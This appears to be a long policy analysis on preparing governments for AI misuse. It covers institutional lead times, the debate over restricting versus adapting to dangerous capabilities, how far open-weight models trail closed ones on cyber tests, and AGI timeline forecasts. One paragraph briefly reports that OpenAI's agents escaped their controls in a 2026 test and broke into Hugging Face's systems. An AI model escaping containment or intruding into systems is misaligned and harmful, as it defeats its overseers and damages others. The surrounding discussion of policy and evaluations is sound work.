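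ODNI's fact sheet quotes nothing from the draft, so outsiders can't use it to check the charge that the analysis was poor. The complaint about the president's priorities is weaker, because a forecast that contradicts a government's policy can still be right, and it is the kind of forecast the government can learn most from.

The office that closed the group now leads a new White House task force on AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration announced an executive order and an agreement with AI companies in September 2026, and that the vice president preferred working with the companies to regulating them. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026), and at its first meeting it set up committees and a study of risks (Reuters, *US’s AI task force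 sets path for study and reviews*, 2026). But it is working to a 120-day deadline, which is better suited to urgent problems than to forecasting the 2040s.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

The US Congress has asked the Pentagon to look further ahead. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the defence secretary to set up a committee of senior officials and officers by 1 April 2026. The committee must analyse how AI may develop "across multiple time horizons", including towards AGI, and how adversaries might use it. It must also propose defences against such use and a policy for systems more advanced than any that exist. The deputy defence secretary must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

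The law requires the committee to meet at least every three months, so it should have met at least twice by December 2026. No news report of a meeting seems to have appeared, but this is weak evidence that it has not met, because the law does not require the Pentagon to announce meetings. The report will be a better test, especially if it gives dates, costs and the names of responsible officials.

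Officials told government auditors that another Pentagon body, a council for coordinating the responsible use of AI, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because they had other priorities. The office in charge had filled only three of ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The steering committee has higher-ranking members and a legal deadline, which should help it avoid a similar lapse. But its members also run the armed forces, and the law that created it expires on 31 December 2027.

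### Why official horizons are short

Elections and short budgets discourage governments from preparing for distant harms. A British minister who starts an eight-year project in 2027 will probably face two general elections before it opens. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Congress funds most federal agencies one year at a time, and Britain's current plans for departments' day-to-day spending end in 2029.

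Standards of evidence also favour the near future. Requiring data or intelligence before spending public money protects taxpayers from officials who exaggerate threats, but it favours preparing for floods, which have long records, over attacks that nobody has tried. Officials could keep this standard for judging how likely an attack is in the next two years, and decide which defences to start based on how long each would take to develop. They would then need only a plausible case that a defence will be useful after 2035, not proof that somebody already plans the attack.

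The last difficulty is that nobody is responsible for the whole of a risk that crosses departments. Britain assigns each risk to a lead department, which works well when one department has most of the expertise. An AI-assisted biological attack would involve the departments for health, policing, technology and defence, and each could reasonably leave the most expensive preparations to another. Mengesha and colleagues found that no British body is responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis. The prime minister's new AI Taskforce could take on that job.

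### Institutions that take years to build

The table shows how long some comparable institutions took to create.

| Institution | Precedent | Start | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | UK AI Security Institute | Announced, April 2023 | First published tests, May 2024 | 1 year |
| Near-miss reporting | US aviation | Fatal crash, December 1974 | Independent system opened, April 1976 | 16 months |
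| Compulsory incident reporting | US critical infrastructure | Law passed, March 2022 | Final rule missed its October 2025 deadline | Over 3½ years |
| Emergency powers | UK Civil Contingencies Act | Fuel protests and floods, autumn 2000 | Law passed, November 2004 | 4 years |
| Trained reserve | Estonia's volunteer cyber unit | Cyberattacks, 2007 | Official unit, 2011 | 4 years |
| Law with an end date | US cyber information sharing | Early bill, November 2011 | Law passed, December 2015 | 4 years |
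| International agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group, 1980 | In force, 1997 | 17 years |

Nearly all of these projects succeeded, and most followed a shock that made them urgent. A government that acts before any disaster may take longer.

The AI Security Institute moved quickly because it had generous funding and could hire people from AI companies. Its scientists are now testing the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The institute could easily lose this expertise because companies can pay its staff more, and multi-year funding would help it keep them. Testers who depend on voluntary access may also hesitate to publish unwelcome results, and a legal right of access would help with this. A company could also present a limited test as official approval of its model, which would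 be harder to do if the institute published what each test left out.

**Reporting incidents and near misses.** In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding, but the warning had not reached other airlines. The aviation regulator then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots did not trust the body that could punish them. NASA took over the scheme in 1976 and now removes names from reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations, but not for crimes or accidents.

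AI companies have less freedom to stay silent about incidents than they did. Mengesha and colleagues list reporting laws in force in California since January 2026 and the European Union since August, with New York to follow in January 2027. They warn that these laws rest on the assumption that whoever receives a report can act on it. The British government said on 12 October 2026 that it would consider how companies could report serious AI incidents and near misses, possibly through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, but it has not settled the details. The White House task force has also told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Threats may produce reports of serious incidents that are hard to hide, but experience in aviation suggests that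 people report near misses when it is safe to do so. If the protection goes too far, a careless company could use reporting to avoid penalties. Attackers could also learn from leaked reports.

**Emergency powers.** A government might need to order a data centre to shut down an AI system within hours. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make emergency regulations, but these lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. The government is now seeking views for a review of the act. The October measures include work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, which may spread faster than other emergencies.

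Parliament can act much faster than the four years in the table. It passed the Coronavirus Act in six days in March 2020, partly because a bill had already been drafted for influenza, but members had little time to examine it. Powers written in advance can get proper scrutiny, though ministers may still misuse them. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and within weeks the authorities had used it to put climate activists under house arrest. The state of emergency lasted almost two years, and the government then made some of the powers permanent. Powers over AI could also be used to silence critics or damage a rival company, so a law granting them should require quick review by a court as well as by Parliament.

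**Trained reserves.** Estonia has a unit of volunteers, many with ordinary jobs in computing, who help when a cyberattack overwhelms the government's own staff. The Cabinet Office has trained more than 4,500 British civil servants in crisis management since 2023, but few could investigate a malfunctioning AI agent. In the United States, Congress has ordered a study of how to organise military reservists for cyber operations (Congressional Research Service, *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026).

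A reserve can add fewer people in an emergency than it has members. If 400 of its 1,000 members protect hospitals and power companies in their normal jobs, calling them up during a national attack would take them away from where they are most needed, so the reserve would add only 600 people. Members' skills also go out of date quickly, so they need regular exercises with current AI models. Conflicts of interest are another danger, because many of the best-qualified people work for AI companies that sell to governments. In 2025, for example, the US Army made senior technologists from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir part-time officers.

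**Laws with review dates.** A law written for the AI of 2027 will probably need changing by 2032. Legislators can require a review by a certain date while the law stays in force, or they can make the law expire unless they renew it. Expiry is safer for intrusive powers because they end if legislators do nothing, but for the same reason it is dangerous for protective measures. For example, the American law that encouraged companies to share information about cyber threats expired on 30 January 2026, and the Congressional Research Service reported in April that Congress was still considering whether to renew it. Reviews can also fail if the reviewers work for the department that wrote the law or if lobbyists use each review to weaken it. Using independent reviewers and requiring ministers to reply to their findings would reduce both risks.

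The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975 after only a few years of negotiation, but it had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Negotiators worked on an inspection system from 1995 until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention took longer to negotiate, partly because it included inspections. Its members finished destroying their declared stockpiles in 2023.

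Countries negotiating an agreement on dangerous AI would face a similar choice between speed and verification. The agreement could also be unfair if the countries that lead in AI used it to hold others back. The British government promised in October to support AI verification, which means checking claims about how developers have built and tested their systems, but it has not yet given most of the details. Researchers can start work on verification years before governments are ready to negotiate, so it is one of the few ways to get an enforceable treaty sooner.

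## Is it better to restrict dangerous AI capabilities or to adapt to them?

Over ten to twenty years, governments will probably have to adapt to most dangerous AI capabilities, because nobody has shown how to keep a capability scarce for that long. Restriction can still delay their spread. In cybersecurity, where researchers have measured the delay best, open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the leading closed models in 2026. People who favour restriction disagree with those who favour adaptation mainly about how useful this delay is and whether governments can lengthen it.

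### The case for adaptation

Many safety measures change what AI models can do or who may use them. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect these measures to work less well as more organisations become able to train powerful models. They want society to adapt as well, by reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread. They divide adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying the damage.

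In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, steals secrets from its computers and sells them to a foreign state. The company could avoid some attacks by making its employees' names and contact details harder to find. It could defend itself by training staff to spot the emails and by letting only a few people open the most sensitive files, each time with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it could keep false documents on its servers to mislead the buyer. These measures work whichever model the criminal uses.

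The effects of measures at different stages multiply. If each of the three adaptive measures halved the expected damage, an eighth (12.5%) would remain. Adaptation alone would then be better than a restriction that leaves 5% of the damage while it holds and all of it when it fails, if the restriction had more than about an 8% chance of failing. But if each measure removed only a fifth of the damage, 51% would remain, and the restriction alone would be better unless its chance of failing was above about 49%. Bernardi and colleagues do not estimate how well their suggestions would work, so they leave open which case is closer to the truth.

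In 2025 the policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that no restriction can last because costs keep falling. The best models cost more to train each year, but reaching a given level of performance costs less. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train in 2026 would cost $1 million in 2030 and $1,000 in 2036.

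Two prices are a weak basis for a ten-year projection, but the cost of using models has also dropped quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. On cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

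Falling costs matter less to a government that only wants to monitor the most advanced models, because few companies can afford the computing clusters to train them. But a government that wants to keep a particular AI capability from terrorists has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

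The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan add that restriction is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. A much cheaper way to train models could make the restriction fail suddenly, and the damage would be greater if nobody had prepared for it. They made this argument in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

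They also expect that a government trying to prevent this would keep extending its control, first over open-weight models and then perhaps over research. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of the restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

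The brittleness argument is strong against restricting capabilities instead of adapting to them, but much weaker against doing both. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a company gradually gives more people access to a model so that others have time to prepare.

### The case for restriction

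Societies usually adapt to a technology by learning from the harm it causes. As Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, and teenagers brought down large shopping sites, before internet security improved. Countries could recover from that damage, but the first engineered epidemic might kill millions of people before countries could learn from it. Toner agrees that a single attack could be that bad.

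Officials can lift a restriction on a model that turns out to be harmless, although governments don't always give up powers they no longer need. But publishing a dangerous model's parameters creates what AISI calls "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". This is a good reason to delay publication while people are still unsure what a model can do.

Supporters of restriction have quite different aims. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want to keep dangerous models from malicious users indefinitely. As Toner describes their plan, governments would track advanced chips, and developers would guard their models' parameters and build in safeguards. Microsoft wants governments to create legal powers in advance. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes starting with testing and monitoring, then limiting access to computing power if necessary. The company also wants governments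 and industry to strengthen potential targets before a capability spreads.

Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI argues that attackers adapt faster than their victims, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. He therefore thinks companies "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

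Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, gives an example on the other side. During a test in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Delangue says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, a claim Papadatos considers overstated. Both sides also have commercial interests, since Hugging Face depends on open models, while OpenAI and Microsoft sell access to closed ones.

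### How long the adaptation buffer lasts

The usual way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open-weight model on a set of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its parameters on 4 November 2026. It was still the leading open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days.

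Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give a similar comparison for cybersecurity. The table lists these estimates with others from Epoch AI and AISI.

| When | What the tests covered | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| December 2026 | General ability | 3 months, or 6 for the best American model | Raschka |
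| Most of 2025 | Cybersecurity | 6–10 months | AISI |
| July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

The same model's lag is usually longer for cybersecurity than for general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was two months behind on general ability when Moonshot published it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares its hacking ability with that of an Anthropic model from June, which puts its cybersecurity lag at about five months.

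One possible reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Closed models refuse many dangerous requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about mathematics. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The Decoder suggests this may explain an earlier Kimi model's poor results on cybersecurity tests.

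The security company Irregular gives another explanation in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It attributes the gap less to missing knowledge than to difficulty in carrying out long operations reliably. This fits AISI's July results, in which the best open-weight model was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind on a simulated attack with 32 steps. However, AISI could not tell whether the model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going.

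Neither weakness seems to last long. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint assessment by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest closed models on preliminary cybersecurity tests. Four months later, the parameters of Kimi K3's successor were public, and the new model completed a long simulated attack in three of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for Mythos 5. These tests were different from July's, and ten attempts are too few to rank the two models. The simulated networks also had no human defenders, as *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) notes, but each successful attack cost only about $42.

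The true buffer could be longer or shorter than these lags. A company may have a capability for months before it releases a model, but that gives a hospital extra time only if the company warns it. Some attackers will get past a closed model's safeguards or steal its parameters, and for them the buffer ends early. AISI warns that its results apply only to cybersecurity. No comparable estimate seems to be public for biology, where the buffer's length would matter most.

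### What the delay achieved in 2026

Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 was the clearest test so far of restricting a model to give defenders time. According to Epoch AI, the company limited access because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous, and it began an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software.

Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about a month. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon succeeded in two of ten. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concludes that the defenders' head start was disappearing faster than expected. But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI could monitor its users and ban them. Measured by when anyone could download a similar model, the delay lasted about seven months,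 from April until Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters came out in November.

In June the US government added its own restriction, ordering Anthropic under export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, as Martin reports. Anthropic already controlled who could use the model, so the order probably stopped few additional attackers. It could have done more harm to defenders, because it applied to a German hospital's security team as well as to a hostile intelligence agency. The order also didn't cover models developed in China. At best it kept this level of ability from some foreign attackers for about five months.

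OpenAI calls the period before advanced hacking tools become widely available the "defender's window". Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, describes this period as a limited opportunity to strengthen protections. In *The Defender’s Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders earlier in the year. OpenAI has also committed $1 billion over six months to subsidise defensive tools for local governments, infrastructure operators and the maintainers of open-source software.

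These figures show what the companies put in, but there is much less public evidence of what defenders fixed. Brockman gives one small example, in which an OpenAI model found 13 security problems on his personal website in about 15 minutes, then fixed them in an hour. But this was a simple site with a willing owner, and a hospital with hundreds of old devices could not repair its systems that way. Sceptics have pointed out that no catastrophe followed the launch of GPT-5.5. That could mean the danger was smaller than Anthropic feared, or that the safeguards on closed models worked.

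The experience of 2026 counts against the worry that limiting access to AI models makes people complacent about defence. The companies that restricted their models also paid for defensive work while the limits were in place. It is harder to say whether hospitals and water companies did much to improve their defences in that time.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, have completed AISI's hardest simulated attack, which Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed to complete. OpenAI released the first of the two in September 2026. If open-weight models remain four to seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model should complete that attack between January and April 2027. The NCSC also expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's closed ones in 2027.

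### Comparing the buffer with lead times

When a defence's lead time is longer than the buffer, a government needs to start on it before the dangerous capability first appears. The table shows how far ahead, using rough lead times for a rich country. It assumes a five-month buffer, based on the cybersecurity results, and then adds two years of delay.

| Defence | Lead time | Latest start with a 5-month buffer | Latest start with two more years |
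|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching of office systems | 1–2 years | 7–19 months before | After the capability appears |
| Stockpile of reusable respirators | 1–3 years | 7–31 months before | From 7 months before to 17 months after |
| Sequencing for unknown pathogens | 3–8 years | About 2½–7½ years before | About ½–5½ years before |
| Cleaner air in most buildings | 10–20 years | About 9½–19½ years before | About 7½–17½ years before |

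With the present buffer, a government that waits to see the capability will be late with patching, respirators, sequencing and ventilation. Two more years would make waiting safe for patching and nearly safe for respirators, and would help a good deal with sequencing but hardly at all with ventilation. Restriction therefore helps most with defences that take one to five years to put in place. A government that wants cleaner buildings by 2040 has to start without knowing when the danger will come.

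Two years is a realistic figure to consider because Toner finds that many supporters of restriction, when she presses them, mainly want to delay open releases by a year or two. She favours targeted delays too, so the two sides are closer on this point than their slogans suggest. But Moonshot needed only about five months to match Mythos 5, so a two-year delay would require developers in several countries, including China, to cooperate.

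The case for delay also varies with the threat. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the newest models to find and repair flaws, and victims can often recover from an attack, so a few months of limited access combined with fast repairs seems sensible. Longer restrictions are easier to justify for the most dangerous biological capabilities, because AI models cannot install ventilation or staff a laboratory, and a severe epidemic could be impossible to reverse. Active Site's trial suggests that the need for practical skill still gives some protection, but nobody knows for how long.

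### What could settle the disagreement

More measurements would help to settle how long the buffer is. If open-weight models take well over seven months to match GPT-6 Astra at hacking, restriction will look more useful. If they take three months, adaptation becomes more urgent and waiting for a warning makes less sense. Regularly comparing open and closed models on biology would be even more valuable, provided that testers kept dangerous details private.

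It is harder to judge whether new AI models help attackers or defenders more. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. That history is encouraging for software companies, but Papadatos's hospital may have the same tools and still lack the staff to act on what they find.

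The open release of Kimi K3.1 Pro is a rough test of this. The case for restricting similar models will be weaker if losses at hospitals, councils and utilities stay close to their earlier trend through 2027, but Papadatos's argument will be stronger if losses rise sharply where organisations were slow to install patches. The result won't be conclusive, because attackers will also gain access to other models during the year.

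The two sides also disagree about what governments can do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires money, new laws and cooperation among many agencies, and that the US federal government is not good at this. They think restriction is tempting partly because a president can order it alone. They propose making ordinary government work better, which could easily take longer than five months. A weak government would also struggle to enforce lasting restrictions, since it would have to watch more people as costs fall.

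Governments could measure repairs as well as spending. For example, they could publish the share of hospitals and water companies that fix a serious security flaw within two weeks, before and after each new model. If the share rises quickly when defenders get early access, even a short delay to public release is worthwhile. If it barely changes, a longer delay would achieve little until those organisations have the staff and equipment to use the extra time.

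## Is a twenty-year plan worth making if AGI may come much sooner?

A twenty-year plan is still worth making if AGI may arrive within a few years, but that possibility should change what goes into it. Better AI may soon do years of research in months, so some research can wait. AI will probably help less with winning public agreement, putting up buildings and negotiating treaties.

### The case against slow preparation

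Suppose AGI arrives at the start of 2030 and makes every kind of work ten times faster. A government that began a twelve-year project at the start of 2027 would have nine years of work left, which would take about eleven months. If it had waited until 2030 to start, the whole project would take about fourteen months. Starting three years early would therefore bring the finish forward by less than four months, and the project might still be too late for the first attacks. The government would have done better to spend the money on something it could finish before 2030.

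When Sarma and colleagues wrote their review in early 2026, some credible forecasters, including the heads of leading AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. The review warns that events could then overtake much of the institutional preparation it recommends, but treats this as "an argument for urgency" and not as a reason to give up. That is sensible advice for work that can go faster, but urgency may not speed up a treaty or a building programme.

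### How soon the AI Futures Project expects it

The best-known forecasts that AGI will come soon are from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that Daniel Kokotajlo runs. One milestone it forecasts is the automated coder, an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for reaching this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the project moved its dates slightly earlier again. Brendan Halstead, another of its forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

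The project also forecasts when AI will match or surpass the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work. According to a reader's comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median in August was less than two and a half years away, or before the spring of 2029. All these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down.

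One of the project's methods is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them twenty times as fast. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed. That takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If programmers are only 1.2 times as fast today, the date moves to 2029. If the doubling also takes ten months instead of five, it moves to 2032.

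The starting figures are the weak point because the estimated doubling time draws on surveys in which Anthropic's employees said how much AI speeds them up, and programmers in METR's earlier trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The AI Futures Project accepts that employees probably overestimate the effect, but argues that this would not explain the growth unless the bias had also been growing. Two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. The same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, though they tried to do so before looking at the results.

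An automated coder would also not be AGI. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026), the broadcaster Rob Wiblin argues that coding is a shrinking part of what AI researchers do, and that AI could lag by many years on the messier parts. He reports a rule of thumb from METR that, of the tasks on which an AI succeeds half the time on average, it always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. A company cannot replace its staff with AI if it still needs them for that last third. However, AI may already be acquiring one of the messier skills. In preliminary results cited by the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at judging which research is worth pursuing, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

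### A twelve-year project under two forecasts

LEAP's figures imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so a twelve-year project that starts in January 2027 would have about an 80% chance of being ready before AGI. But the panel still expects AI to change society substantially over that period. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that its effect would be comparable to electricity's and a 35% chance that it would be larger.

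Kokotajlo's own probabilities lead to the opposite answer. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists them by US presidential term. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI matches top experts before January 2029, 35% in the following term, 13% in the next, and 24% after January 2037. He also gives about a 10% chance that it takes more than 25 years. If the probability falls at a constant rate from 24% to 10% between those two dates, the project has about a 22% chance of being ready first.

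The two forecasts concern different milestones. LEAP's definition of AGI requires that it be on sale at a limited price and that most of the panel agree it exists, which probably makes LEAP's date later. But these requirements explain only part of the difference between the forecasts.

AGI and widespread misuse may also come at different times. People may need years to get access to the most capable models, gather materials and learn to use them for an attack. The table shows how a gap between the two changes the chance that the project is ready before widespread misuse begins. It spreads LEAP's 20% evenly over the years to 2039.

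| When widespread misuse begins | LEAP experts | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years before AGI | 75% | 19% |
| When AGI arrives | 80% | 22% |
| 2 years after AGI | 83% | 24% |
| 6 years after AGI | 90% | 37% |
| 10 years after AGI | 97% | 72% |

On Kokotajlo's figures, the project would need a lag of about seven and a half years to have an even chance. Slow access alone is very unlikely to cause a lag that long. The best open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, and the AI Futures Project estimates the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about seven months. A lag of several years is easier to imagine in biology, where attackers also need laboratory skill. In cybersecurity, misuse could well become widespread before AGI.

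"Ready first" is a strict test, however, because a defence that arrives after the first attacks still protects people from later ones. If misuse begins in 2031 and grows until 2045, a project finished in 2039 is in place for the worst years.

Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years away to a hundred. He thinks planners should take the whole range seriously instead of choosing between short and long timelines. By his figures, a book that takes five years to have an effect has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. By the same reasoning, a twelve-year project would keep much less of its value if Kokotajlo's forecast is right.

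### Work that cannot wait for better AI

Even people who expect AGI soon have a reason to begin some slow projects now. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that some problems will arrive before AI can manage them, and that some opportunities to prevent harm will close early. They accept that it is often right to leave a problem to a later, trustworthy superintelligence. Someone who searches for new drugs by hand today, for example, will contribute little once AI can search much faster.

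For a planner, time lags are the most important of their reasons. Suppose again that AGI arrives in 2030, but speeds up only half of the twelve-year project. Research and design take six years, and AGI makes them ten times faster. Consultation, construction and negotiation take the other six, and continue at the old pace.

| What the government does from 2027 to 2029 | Project ready |
|---|---|
| Nothing | August 2036 |
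| Three years of research and design | April 2036 |
| Three years of slow work | August 2033 |

Doing three years of research early saves about four months, while doing three years of the slow work early saves all three years. A government can't always do the slow work first, because builders need a design and negotiators need to know what to ask for. But it can often start with a rough design and improve it later.

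MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a delay that better science would not have shortened. American regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they have to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Officials could write a faster emergency procedure in advance. That would take little research, but somebody would have to argue for it and a legislature or agency would have to agree.

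Their case is weaker for construction and treaties than it first appears. They expect AI to lead to an "industrial explosion" in which robots do much of the world's physical work, so construction might eventually speed up too. They also expect AI to help rivals find deals and check that each side keeps its promises. Verification was one reason the Chemical Weapons Convention took 17 years, so AI might speed up similar treaties. These benefits would probably arrive well after the first AGI, because somebody has to build the robots and governments have to trust the checks.

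Consent is harder to speed up, because voters need time to decide whether they want emergency powers over data centres or a levy for cleaner air, and legislators need time to examine the details. An AI that could persuade everyone to agree within a week would not solve this problem, and MacAskill and Moorhouse list very persuasive AI among the dangers.

Early decisions can also last. The main treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and countries are now settling norms for autonomous weapons that may shape how many they build. A norm about publishing the parameters of dangerous models would also have lasting effects, because nobody can recall a model after its release. Another argument for planning early is that the United States and China could agree to share the benefits of superintelligence only while neither knows which of them will get it first. This is a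 good reason to negotiate early about power between countries, but it has little bearing on criminals or terrorists.

Leaving the problem of misuse to later AI carries a further risk, because AI may well help attackers before it helps governments stop them. An attacker needs AI that is good at only one dangerous task, whereas a government needs AI it can trust across a whole defence, and permission to use it.

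### How timing changes the value of work

Some early work is also wasted because people prepare for the wrong thing, which is a reason to wait. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) compares this to nearsightedness, since a distant threat is hard to see clearly. A specialist may spend ten years on one danger and then find that another mattered more, or that someone would have solved the problem anyway.

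Ord also gives several reasons to work early. Changing direction saves more effort the sooner it happens. People who train early in their careers can use that training for longer. Work that attracts more people or money can multiply, and some tasks must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while early work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These are guesses, and the true ratios must vary a great deal between projects.

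For misuse, his argument supports training epidemiologists and security engineers before writing a detailed response to one imagined attack, because trained people can turn to whatever threat appears. It also supports early work on laboratories that can look for any pathogen.

But Ord was writing in 2014, when a survey of experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040. He recommended general preparation for "the next decade" and more specific research afterwards, and that decade is now over. His Forethought essay adds that direct work on AI safety and governance is more valuable now because it gets less attention than it will later. The reasons for postponing specific defences are therefore weaker than they were, especially for threats that people can already see.

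He also warns that the world will look very different if AGI arrives late. By 2035 other companies may lead in AI, China may make its own advanced chips, and public opinion may allow laws that are impossible today. A long plan should not depend on the cooperation of particular companies that exist in 2026.

### Making the time by policy

Governments could also try to delay the most advanced AI until they are prepared. *AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes one way to do this, called Plan A. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, and nobody builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* says that superintelligence would have come in 2030 in the scenario without the deal, and calls the proposal "the least bad plan we currently know of".

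Under Plan A, all AI research becomes public so that countries can see what others are doing and enforce limits. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which spreads power. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes slower research, more openness and more widely shared power as the plan's three main elements. The countries also enter what the project calls "mutually assured compute destruction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence.

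The AI Futures Project recommends Plan A but does not predict that governments will adopt it. It wrote the plan as a detailed story because it thinks many AI policies look workable until someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed.

Plan A makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that the companies will not slow down by themselves, but that two rival governments will agree in time to make them do so. It also assumes that each government can detect secret projects in the other's territory, and that the agreement will survive for eleven years, through at least one change of American president. If these assumptions hold, a twelve-year project that starts in 2027 would finish a year before superintelligence.

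Supporters can point to some interest in the idea. Wiblin notes that more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for international work on tools to manage the speed of AI development. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord says he thinks a treaty between the United States and China on superintelligence is possible. But a deal in 2029 is little more than two years away, and Kokotajlo's figures imply a 28% chance that AI will match top experts before that year begins. Kokotajlo has already revised his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, according to Lawfare.

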